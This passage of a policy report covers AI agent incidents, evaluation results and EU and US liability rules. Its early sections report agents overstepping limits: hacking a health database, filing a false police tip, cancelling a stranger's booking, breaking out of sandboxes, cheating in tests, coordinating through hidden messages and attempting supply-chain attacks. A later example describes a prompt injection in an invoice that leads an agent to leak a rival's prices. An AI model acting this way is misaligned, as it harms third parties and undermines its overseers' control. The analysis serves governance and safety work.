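| Outcome | Break-in at Hugging Face | 19 unsanctioned actions, no known harm | Attacks on real organisations | Attempts to reach confidential records |
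| Deployer's explanation | Impossible tasks, persistence, messages between agents | Persistence, hard or faulty tasks, open internet, unclear instructions | Misconfigured network | Impossible task and orders to continue |

### Outside the hacking tests

Agents have also caused trouble while doing more ordinary work. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while conducting research, in a case that emerged in September. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had filed a false murder tip with police in Philadelphia and submitted a federal form against instructions, according to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026).

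ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* describes a software developer in Melbourne who asked his personal agent to book a gym class and was placed fourth on the waiting list. He asked whether the agent could move him up, but it had already done so by cancelling another customer's booking, which it could not restore. The gym's software never checked whether a booking belonged to the person cancelling it.

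The only loss was a place in a class, but no attacker or hacking test was involved. Either of two ordinary limits could have prevented it. The gym's system could have rejected the cancellation, or the agent's harness could have asked the developer before cancelling anything, and he would probably have noticed that the booking was not his.

Businesses have suffered larger losses, including deleted production databases and payments entered in the wrong unit. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software, and such collections are weak evidence of how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many similar tasks went well.

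ITWeb also reports a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK research organisation, which found 698 incidents in more than 183,000 transcripts of user interactions that people had shared publicly. In a later analysis, serious incidents had risen from 1.9 to 14.1 per 30 days. These figures are hard to interpret because people are more likely to share a strange conversation than a dull one, and agents may have been doing more work.

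### How much was due to the model?

AISI's tests allow a rough comparison between models under the same general settings. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

If all the runs were independent, a gap at least this large between the two models would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The nine Mythos runs were not fully independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The faulty prompts may also have affected one model more than the other. The model probably made a difference, but these data are not enough to tell how much.

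Other tests rank the models differently.

| Test | What the percentage measures | Results |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July incident | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Mythos 5: 21%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 3% |
| AISI, July study of cheating | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Mythos Preview: 7.8%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6% |
| AISI, September simulation | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% |
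| OpenAI's own test | How often the model went beyond the authorised target | GPT-6 Astra: 0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% |

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports the cheating rates. AISI counted as cheating any out-of-scope or prohibited action an agent took to achieve its goal. The two AISI results from July don't contradict each other, because Mythos Preview is an earlier model than Mythos 5, but they show that knowing who developed a model is a poor guide to how it will behave.

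The results for GPT-6 Astra are harder to reconcile. In September, AISI announced that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, in simulations that put no real project at risk. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people use. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates in the table, which come from runs with OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off.

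By contrast, OpenAI reports in its system card that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for presenting Astra as much better behaved while leaving out the outside findings, although the system card did include outside evaluations.

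Both sets of results could be correct. AISI's percentage counts completed attacks, and a weaker model could make the same attempt and fail, so the percentage may partly reflect skill. Astra might also respect a clearly marked target yet go out of scope when an indirect route looks promising. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, which OpenAI acknowledges as a limitation of its own evaluations. A deployer therefore can't assume that an agent in a different deployment will exceed its task at any of these rates.

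In Anthropic's weakened-sandbox tests, Mythos 5.2 reached outside the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5, which is the clearest evidence that models differ under the same settings. OpenAI's investigation provides the clearest evidence that settings affect behavior. Besides the harness experiment, OpenAI compared agents with different reasoning budgets and found that those allowed to work longer were more likely to join the improvised message board. They also had more time to find it, so extra compute didn't necessarily make them more inclined to break rules.

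Settings can also make an action impossible, while the model affects how often the agent attempts it. If AISI had blocked the internet, Mythos 5 could not have contacted an open-source maintainer, however often it tried. With the internet open, the number of attempts depended partly on the model. A deployer choosing between a better-behaved model and a tighter network should therefore tighten the network first if the task allows it.

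### What a controlled comparison would need

None of these incidents shows the effect of a single setting, because the deployers had loosened several before anything went wrong. AISI allowed internet access and switched off the classifiers in the same runs. OpenAI's agents had large reasoning budgets, impossible tasks and few safeguards. Nobody can tell from the incidents alone whether restoring one safeguard would have prevented them.

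Public accounts often leave out the agents' settings. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports on 59 incidents collected by Manifold Security, an AI security company. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, and 24% fully explained the root cause. Across the incidents, 92% of the core details about the agents' setup, such as their instructions and reasoning settings, were missing or incomplete. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active.

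Researchers at Texas A&M University have come closest to a controlled comparison. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, they rebuilt reported incidents as 108 offline tests, according to the Japanese-language site HeadTopics. Each test had two versions that differed only in whether the suspected cause was present. A program then inspected the final state of the files and data, so the result did not depend on what the agent reported.

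The researchers reproduced the original harm in 96 of the tests, though they sometimes had to use older models or adjust the environment. With the five current models, harm recurred in at most about 30% of cases. Of 72 cases with actual harm, 23 came from acting on the wrong target and 21 from serious actions that ran without confirmation or a cap. Repeating a rule such as "don't change anything" in the user's instructions did not prevent most of the harm. These findings support limits outside the prompt, but because the tests started from known failures, they can't show how often such failures happen in normal work.

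To measure the effect of each setting, a tester would keep the model and tasks the same and randomly assign runs to different settings. Four settings, such as internet access, classifiers, token budget and approval, give 16 combinations if each is either tight or loose. Testing all 16 matters because the settings may interact. For example, a classifier may make much more difference when the agent has internet access than when it doesn't.

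The internet would have to be simulated so that a failure couldn't hurt anyone, and each run would need its own copy so that agents couldn't find each other's messages. The tester should include both solvable and impossible tasks, because impossible ones seem to increase the risk.

Such an experiment needs many more runs than AISI's 122. If agents went out of scope in 6% of runs with a loose setting and 3% with a tight one, reliably detecting the difference would take about 750 runs with each. The same 1,500 runs could test all four settings, because each setting would be loose in half of them, though measuring how the settings interact would take more. At AISI's estimate of $85 for a long run, 1,500 runs would cost $127,500. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in API credits to investigate the OpenAI incident.

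## Duties that laws and contracts place on developers and deployers

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties mainly by a company's role and the purpose of its AI system, and much less by an agent's tools, permissions and token budget. A company whose agent pays out $50,000 an hour may therefore have fewer duties under the Act than one whose agent only ranks job applications.

### Providers and deployers in the EU

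*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines the two main roles. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. An organisation that develops a system for its own use can also be a provider. A deployer uses an AI system "under its authority" for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity.

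The Act treats a model separately from the systems built on it. In the invoice example, the developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, the accounting-software firm is the provider of an AI system, and the company is the deployer. The clerk presumably has no separate legal role, because she uses the agent under the company's authority. If the company instead wrote its own harness around a commercial model, it would probably be both the provider and the deployer of that system. A programmer whose agent sorts her holiday photos is neither a provider nor a deployer.

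The EU's AI Act also covers providers and deployers in other countries if people use their system's output in the EU, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. For example, an American firm that runs an agent in Ohio to screen applicants for a Paris office is covered.

The Act exempts research and testing on systems and models that have not yet reached the market, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act describes as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment. It is unclear how this would apply to evaluations like those of July 2026, even if they had fallen under EU law. OpenAI meant to keep its agents in a sandbox, whereas AISI deliberately gave its agents access to the open internet. GPT-5.6 Sol was also already a commercial model, so the exemption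 might not have covered any tests of it.

### Two agents with the same tools

Suppose the company buys two agents built on the same model, with the same approval settings and token budget. Both can read documents, change database records and send email. One pays suppliers' invoices, and the other screens job applicants.

The Act has much stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others are high-risk because of the field they are used in. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among these fields. Screening job applicants falls under employment, but paying invoices is not on the list.

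| | Invoice agent | Hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it does with its tools | Opens invoices, records payments, emails suppliers | Opens applications, records rankings, emails applicants |
| High-risk under the Act? | No | Normally yes |
| Main duties of the product builder | Transparency about AI-generated content | Also risk controls, documentation, design for human oversight and a formal assessment |
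| Main duties of the company | Support its staff's understanding of AI | Also follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, keep logs and inform the people affected |

A provider can sometimes conclude that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, confirms that the provider must then document that assessment before marketing the system. This exception would rarely help the builder of a hiring agent, because it excludes systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by their personal characteristics is profiling.

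The two agents have equal autonomy, so autonomy can't explain why only the hiring agent is high-risk. The hiring agent would normally still be high-risk if a recruiter approved every ranking, and the invoice agent would still fall outside the category if it ran all night without approval.

A good argument for basing the rule on purpose is that it adds duties where the deployer's own interest in preventing errors is weakest. If the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier, the company loses its own money, so it already has a reason to set limits. But if the hiring agent rejects a qualified applicant, she bears most of the loss, and the company may never learn of the mistake.

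But agents with ordinary purposes can also harm outsiders. The personal agent in Melbourne that cancelled a stranger's gym booking would not have been high-risk in the EU, and its owner would not have counted as a deployer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had extensive reach and compute, but neither makes a system high-risk under the Act.

### Where autonomy does count

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight measures for a high-risk system to be in proportion to its risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build these measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

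People who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The product should help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answers.

Under *Recital 73*, which explains this article and is reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it cannot override. For the hiring agent's applications, a database that blocks their deletion fits this description much better than an instruction in the prompt not to delete them.

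Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, so the hiring agent could comply even if it sent some rejections automatically, as long as people could oversee it effectively. The main exception is that two people must separately confirm an identification by certain biometric systems before the deployer acts on it, with some exemptions for fields such as law enforcement.

EU data-protection law is stricter here, restricting decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Rejecting a job application may be lawful if a recruiter has really considered it and unlawful if the agent decided alone. If a recruiter approved 200 rejections without reading them, that approval would be poor evidence that a person made the decisions.

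### What the deployer of a high-risk agent must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. For the hiring agent, the company must:

- use the agent according to the provider's instructions
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them
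- inform workers and their representatives before it uses the agent in a way that affects them
- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them

The deployer must also monitor the agent. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may create a serious enough risk, it must suspend that use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must report serious incidents to the provider immediately, and then to the authorities. A serious incident can be a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discriminatory screening could qualify even if the software worked as designed.

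Article 26's duty to suspend use addresses failures like OpenAI's in June 2026, when staff let a test continue after a security alert. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and it leaves deployers to judge when they have reason to suspect a risk.

The duty to choose competent overseers may also be less effective than it seems. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that a company could appoint a trained recruiter with full authority to overrule the agent, and she could still miss most errors. Article 26 does not explicitly require deployers to test overseers with planted mistakes.

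The limit on the logging duty matters when an agent runs on someone else's servers. If the product builder holds the detailed records of tool calls and the company sees only the final rankings, the company can keep few records of its own. It should ask for access to the detailed records before buying the agent, because it may need them to explain a rejection months later.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

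The European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways in which a deployer can take on the provider's duties for a high-risk system:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

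The third route may require no technical change. The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If a manager tells the invoice agent to compare how fast each clerk resolves mismatches and to recommend one of them for promotion, the tools, permissions and budget stay the same, but the agent is now evaluating workers, which is one of the listed employment uses. A single question might not change the intended purpose, but a monthly report that managers use in promotion decisions probably would.

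The company would then have a provider's duties for a product it did not build. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it normally has to help the company. Since the Omnibus, this help explicitly includes supplying enough technical documentation, describing known limitations and failures, and giving targeted access for testing.

The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If the accounting-software firm has done so, the company would have to show that the agent meets the high-risk requirements without any right under Article 25 to the firm's documentation. Most companies would find that impractical and would do better to buy an agent intended for the purpose.

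### Does a new tool, permission or budget change anyone's role?

As long as the invoice agent's purpose stays the same, the company can add a terminal, raise the payment limit and multiply the token budget by ten without becoming a provider under Article 25. These changes could greatly increase the company's possible losses, but the agent would still not be high-risk.

For the hiring agent, the answer depends on whether the change is a substantial modification. A change qualifies only if it is made after the system has reached the market or entered service, and if the provider did not foresee or plan for it in the initial conformity assessment (the check of whether the system meets the Act's requirements). It must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

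| Change to the hiring agent | Probably not a substantial modification | Possibly a substantial modification |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | A calendar tool that the provider assessed as an option | A web-search tool that brings applicants' social-media posts into the ranking |
| A wider permission | Access to a second folder of similar applications | The right to send rejections that a recruiter previously had to approve |
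| A larger token budget | More tokens for unusually long applications | A budget so far above the tested range that it affects accuracy or oversight |

These are interpretations of the definition, and the line is still uncertain. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels research centre CERRE, says the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines in June on high-risk classification, the division of responsibilities between companies, and substantial modification. The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" among the technology codes for bodies that assess high-risk systems, but the entry attaches no duties to agents.

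Whether a customer's choices count as a substantial modification depends largely on what the provider planned for. If the provider's assessment covers 20 tools and budgets of up to 5 million tokens, the customer can choose anything within that range without making a substantial modification. Under a narrower assessment, the same choice could turn the customer into a provider. But a broad assessment is hard to do well. Ten optional tools, each switched on or off, give 1,024 combinations, even before counting permissions and budgets. The provider will probably have to test the combinations that seem most dangerous and rule out some others.

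A deployer can also breach its duties by making a change that doesn't turn it into a provider. If the instructions require a recruiter to approve every rejection, the company breaches Article 26 when it switches that approval off, whether or not a court later finds that this was a substantial modification. This rule may be more useful in practice, because the company can check whether a change is allowed by reading the instructions.

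### What model developers must do

Articles 53 and 55 of the Act place duties on developers of general-purpose models, whatever their customers do with the models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must document the model for the authorities and tell companies that build on it what it can do, what its limits are and what they need to integrate it. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models can be exempt from some of the documentation duties.

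Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could affect the EU on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 basic calculations, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, and assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise from the models' use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

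These duties are the main way the Act addresses general-purpose agents with a dangerous combination of settings. A coding agent with a terminal and a large budget may not be high-risk under the Act, but its model's developer still has to consider what such agents could do. But the developer can't test every customer's harness, and a deployer may later add tools or compute that the developer never tested.

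The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these duties. A developer can contest its model's classification as posing systemic risk by arguing that the model lacks the most advanced capabilities, and the Commission advises it to submit information such as benchmark results and expected tool use. The developer can't contest the classification by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission regards a model with strong safeguards as still posing systemic risks. It can, however, count those safeguards towards its duty to reduce the risks. A developer in Anthropic's position could not use the classifiers on Fable to argue that the model has no systemic risk.

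These duties may also apply to a model that a developer uses only internally. Under the guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A developer that ran its customer service on an unreleased model might therefore have duties before anyone could buy access to it.

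### When modifying a model creates new duties

The Act does not settle who is responsible after another company modifies a general-purpose model (Orrick, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs*, 2025). Under the Commission's guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. As an indication of such a change, the guidelines look at whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

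If the original training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A company that uses 10^21 FLOP to fine-tune the model on its own invoices is 10,000 times below the threshold. If a modifier can't know or estimate the original figure, the guidelines provide fallback thresholds. A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data.

Adding a tool or widening a permission involves no training, so neither counts toward this threshold. A larger token budget doesn't count either, because the tokens are used for inference. These choices can make an agent far more capable without making the deployer a provider of the model.

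Compute is a convenient test because a company can usually calculate it in advance, and the test spares thousands of small businesses from duties meant for large developers. But compute is a poor measure of risk. A deployer with downloaded weights can weaken a model's trained refusals using a tiny fraction of the original compute, and this may increase risk more than a large amount of harmless training in a new language. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat such a case differently. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

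### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus delayed most of the high-risk rules, so the duties of model developers became enforceable well before those of companies that use high-risk agents.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; duties on staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
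| 2 December 2026 | End of the extra time that older systems had to meet a transparency rule for AI-generated content |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the hiring agent |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the high-risk duties would originally have applied from 2 August 2026. In December 2026, the company with the hiring agent still has a year before Articles 14, 25 and 26 take effect. Data-protection and discrimination law already apply to the agent's decisions, and EU countries may protect workers more strictly than the Act does. The company with the invoice agent must already take steps to help its clerk understand AI.

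The Act will apply to high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor could therefore gain from selling its hiring agent before December 2027 and leaving the design unchanged. But agent products change often, and it is unclear whether adding a tool or changing an approval default would count as a significant design change.

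### American states and Singapore

Some American state laws also separate the duties of developers from those of users. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are aimed mainly at large developers. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risks, and all developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the state. A company that only connects a new tool to its invoice agent has no duties under SB 53, even if the tool could do serious damage.

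Other state rules bind the organisations that use AI. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring and required them to tell people when they use it for hiring decisions. These duties cover an Illinois employer's hiring agent almost two years before the EU's high-risk rules apply to a similar one.

Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI deals more directly with the choices a deployer makes. Besides dividing responsibilities among the parties, it advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data before deploying it. That advice applies equally to the invoice agent and the hiring agent. But the framework is voluntary and carries no penalties of its own for companies that ignore it.

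### What contracts can settle

Contracts can fill in details that the law leaves open. For high-risk systems, Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers of models, tools or services to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Under the Omnibus, authorities will be able to fine companies that breach this duty. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

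Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. If the builder of a hiring agent adds a free, open-source server that reads CVs, the server's author doesn't have to make such an agreement with the builder. A paid tool may cost less in the end if its supplier has to explain how the tool handles unusual applications.

A contract can also move duties between companies in some cases. If a company sells a high-risk agent under its own name, Article 25 allows a contract to assign the provider's obligations differently. The article makes no such allowance for a company that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose. The original provider could promise to do the paperwork, but that company would still legally be the provider.

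Developers set conditions in their terms that statutes may not impose on customers. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment without human review. This directly limits an agent's autonomy, and it could bind the hiring company long before the EU's high-risk duties do. Anthropic's conditions for looser cyber safeguards specify more of the deployer's settings, for example by requiring limits on outgoing network traffic.

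Such terms work only as well as they are enforced. A developer can suspend a customer that breaks them, but it may not be able to tell whether a recruiter read an application before she clicked "reject". In many cases, the hiring company also gets its tool from a product builder that uses the developer's model. The hiring company may have accepted only the builder's terms, so the builder has to pass the developer's conditions on to its customers and check that they comply.

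Contracts between these companies can't settle what they owe to people who never signed them. The builder's terms may make the hiring company responsible for every decision, and the hiring company may promise to cover the builder's losses. Those terms determine which of the two ends up paying, provided that the hiring company has the money. They don't remove any claim that a rejected applicant has against either company under discrimination law, or a supplier's claim after the invoice agent leaks its prices.

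## Who pays when an agent causes harm

Suppose a dishonest supplier hides an instruction in an invoice, and the invoice agent follows it and emails him a competing supplier's prices. The competitor loses a contract and $80,000 in profit. It can sue the dishonestSupplier, but he may have no money or be hard to find. It may instead seek compensation from the company that ran the agent, the accounting-software firm that built it or the developer that trained the model. The competitor has a contract with the company, perhaps with a promise of confidentiality, but none with the other two.

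### Four grounds for responsibility

The usual grounds for making someone pay are that they controlled what caused the harm, could have foreseen it, could have prevented it most cheaply, or profited from the activity behind it. In the price leak, these grounds apply to different parties.

All three businesses controlled something that contributed to the harm. The company gave the agent an email tool and access to every supplier's file. The software firm let the agent send email without approval by default, and the developer trained a model that followed instructions in an invoice. Control can determine who should pay only if one party's choice was the main cause, for instance if the company had switched off an approval step that would have stopped the email.

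All three could have foreseen the leak, because prompt injection is a well-known attack, but they knew different things about the risk. The developer probably had test results showing how often its model follows planted instructions, while only the company knew that its files held rival suppliers' confidential prices.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply should bear their cost. The company could have limited the agent to one supplier's file at a time, which might take its IT staff a day. The software firm could have built that limit once for all its customers. The developer would have needed to train a model that never follows planted instructions, which nobody yet knows how to do. Calabresi's argument favours suing the software firm, or else the company.

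The argument from profit is that people who gain from a risky activity should pay for the harm it causes, because otherwise they will do too much of it. All three businesses gain from the invoice agent. But profit is a poor guide to who could have prevented a particular harm. The developer may have earned less than a dollar from processing the invoice, even if it could have prevented the harm.

### The party best placed on each setting

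The answer is often clearer for a single setting than for the agent as a whole.

| Setting | Party best placed | Why | What can shift responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Developer | It can retrain the model and compare failures across customers | The deployer retrains downloaded weights |
| Defaults | Product builder | One change protects every customer who never opens the settings | The deployer turns off a safe default |
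| Tools | Deployer | It knows which tools the job needs | A tool does more than its builder disclosed |
| Credentials | Deployer | It issues the accounts and can cancel them | The product works only with overly broad access |
| Safeguards | Developer, on its own service | It runs the classifiers | The deployer obtains an exemption or runs the model itself |
| Budget | Deployer | It knows how long the task should take | The product offers no way to cap spending |

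Industry guidance disagrees on how to divide responsibility for an AI agent. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI* compares guidance from Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Anthropic, the Cloud Security Alliance and CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security. Only two of the five assign ownership of an agent's identity, and they divide it differently. Microsoft holds the customer responsible for the agent's actions in all three types of cloud service it describes. AWS assigns final responsibility for behaviour and permissions to whoever assembles the system. The Cloud Security Alliance wants a named "Agent Owner" who cannot delegate ultimate responsibility. CoSAI asks for one responsible party per component, but describes shared responsibility at the highest levels of autonomy.

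Microsoft and AWS sell the platforms on which customers run agents, so they have an interest in leaving responsibility with the customer. They can also reasonably argue that they cannot tell whether an agent that deletes files from a shared drive is causing damage or doing its job, because that depends on what the customer wanted.

### OpenAI's plane-ticket example

In 2023, OpenAI published an early statement of shared duties, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues). It describes a hypothetical user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

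Four parties could have prevented the harm. The developer could have made the model more reliable. The "system deployer", which in the paper also builds the product, could have required approval before the agent acted. The user could have refused to let an unreliable system spend money, and the airline could have required a person's consent to each purchase. Each party can therefore blame the others. In the worst case, someone who could not reasonably have prevented the harm ends up paying for it.

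Shavit and colleagues propose that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. They also propose that society should agree on baseline practices for developers, deployers and users, so that after an accident people can ask who failed to follow them. The right way to divide responsibility may depend on the setting. If an agent makes medical diagnoses in a hospital, more responsibility may fall on the doctor who uses it, but if a company markets it to consumers as a personal diagnostic tool, more may fall on the company.

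These principles can conflict. If everyone follows the baseline and the agent still buys the ticket, nobody has departed from good practice, yet the first principle requires someone to answer for the loss. The paper does not resolve this conflict and says it has no strong recommendations on how to structure accountability.

A smaller version of the example has since happened. Vogel (2026) recounts in *EqualAI CEO* that an investor asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he had to pay a $200 cancellation fee. The product's builder could probably have prevented this at the lowest cost, by requiring confirmation before the assistant booked anything. But few people would sue over $200, so liability gives the builder little incentive to add that step unless many customers complain or a regulator acts.

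### When a precaution is worth its cost

Most claims against a careless company would rest on negligence. Aaron Rieke, a former US Federal Trade Commission official, said at an event in Washington in October that the claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused a legally recognised injury (reported in Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

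In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for whether a precaution was reasonable. A precaution that lowers the probability of a loss L by ΔP is required if its cost, B, is less than the expected loss it prevents, or B < ΔP × L.

Suppose the company with the invoice agent also pays bills for other businesses, so the money at risk belongs to its clients. With payments of up to $5,000 and a three-hour delay in stopping the agent, a bad run can lose at most $375,000. A control that costs $2,000 a year cuts the yearly chance of such a loss from 2% to 1%. It saves 0.01 × $375,000 = $3,750 a year on average, so the company should install it. The control would be worth its cost if it cut the chance by more than about 0.53 percentage points.

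The result depends on the other settings. If a lower payment cap and faster detection have already cut the company's largest possible loss to $62,500, the same control saves only $625 and is no longer required. Using the largest possible loss also overstates the benefit. If a typical bad run loses $100,000, the control saves $1,000, which is half its cost.

The arithmetic is easy, but one party rarely has all the figures.

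| What the test needs | In the example | Who is likely to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the control | $2,000 a year | The company and the software firm |
| Size of the loss | Up to $375,000 | The company, which sets the payment limits |
| Chance of a loss without the control | 2% a year | The software firm and the developer, if they track failures across customers |
| Effect of the control | One percentage point | Perhaps nobody |

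A single company could never measure the last figure from its own experience, because reliably detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 companies with the control and as many without it, all watched for a year. Only a product builder or developer with thousands of customers could make that comparison, and even they may not learn of every failure. According to Vogel, the median incident in Manifold Security's collection took 70 days to discover, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59.

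The test also becomes harder to apply when several parties could prevent the same loss. Suppose the developer could spend $1 million on training that lowers the yearly chance of a $375,000 loss by a tenth of a percentage point at each of 10,000 companies. The expected gain would be $375 per company, or $3.75 million in total, so the developer should do it. If the software firm first introduces a safer default that prevents most of those losses, the same training may no longer be worth its cost. A court that looks at each defendant separately could therefore find both negligent even though only one precaution was needed.

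### What courts have decided so far

Companies have had little success blaming their AI systems. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. As the blogger shyanming recounts in *Agency Is Not a Metaphor*, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and held the airline to what the chatbot had told him. The decision was on a small claim and does not bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information, not an agent's actions. The tribunal also did not have to divide responsibility between the airline and any software supplier.

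In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users could check the summaries themselves. Google develops the model and runs the search product, so the case did not test how to split responsibility between companies.

In an American case, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after months of conversation with an AI companion sued Character Technologies, which ran the app, and Google, which she said had contributed technology. Observer's *A.I. Needs an Audit Trail. It Also Needs Someone to Own It* (2026) reports that Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed against both companies. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks. She also found that the defendants owed users a duty of care because they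 had created the risk, could foresee the harm and could have acted to reduce it. The parties settled in January 2026 before any appeal, so the case set no precedent.

Suppliers can also face claims over their customers' decisions. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a California court allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, which supplies employers with software for screening job applicants. The claimant argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent. If that argument succeeds, the builder of an AI hiring agent could be liable to a rejected applicant even though the employer chose to use the software.

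### Settings as evidence of authority

In *Mobley*, the word "agent" has its older legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf. Agency law determines when the principal, the person or business that gave the agent authority, is liable for what the agent does. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be an agent in this sense. Courts may still apply these rules to decide what a deployer authorised.

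Mondaq explains how a deployer's settings could count as evidence of an agent's authority. A permission switch can show that the deployer expressly authorised a kind of action. If the agent has accepted freight charges for months and the clerk has not intervened, a court might infer that the agent had implied authority to accept them. Because the company lets the agent negotiate by email, a supplier might also reasonably believe that the agent can agree to a new price. Even if the agent had no authority to order 500 chairs, the company may ratify the order by knowingly keeping them.

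The rules are less clear when a consumer's agent accepts a website's terms. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that it is unsettled whether the consumer has then received notice of the terms and given informed consent.

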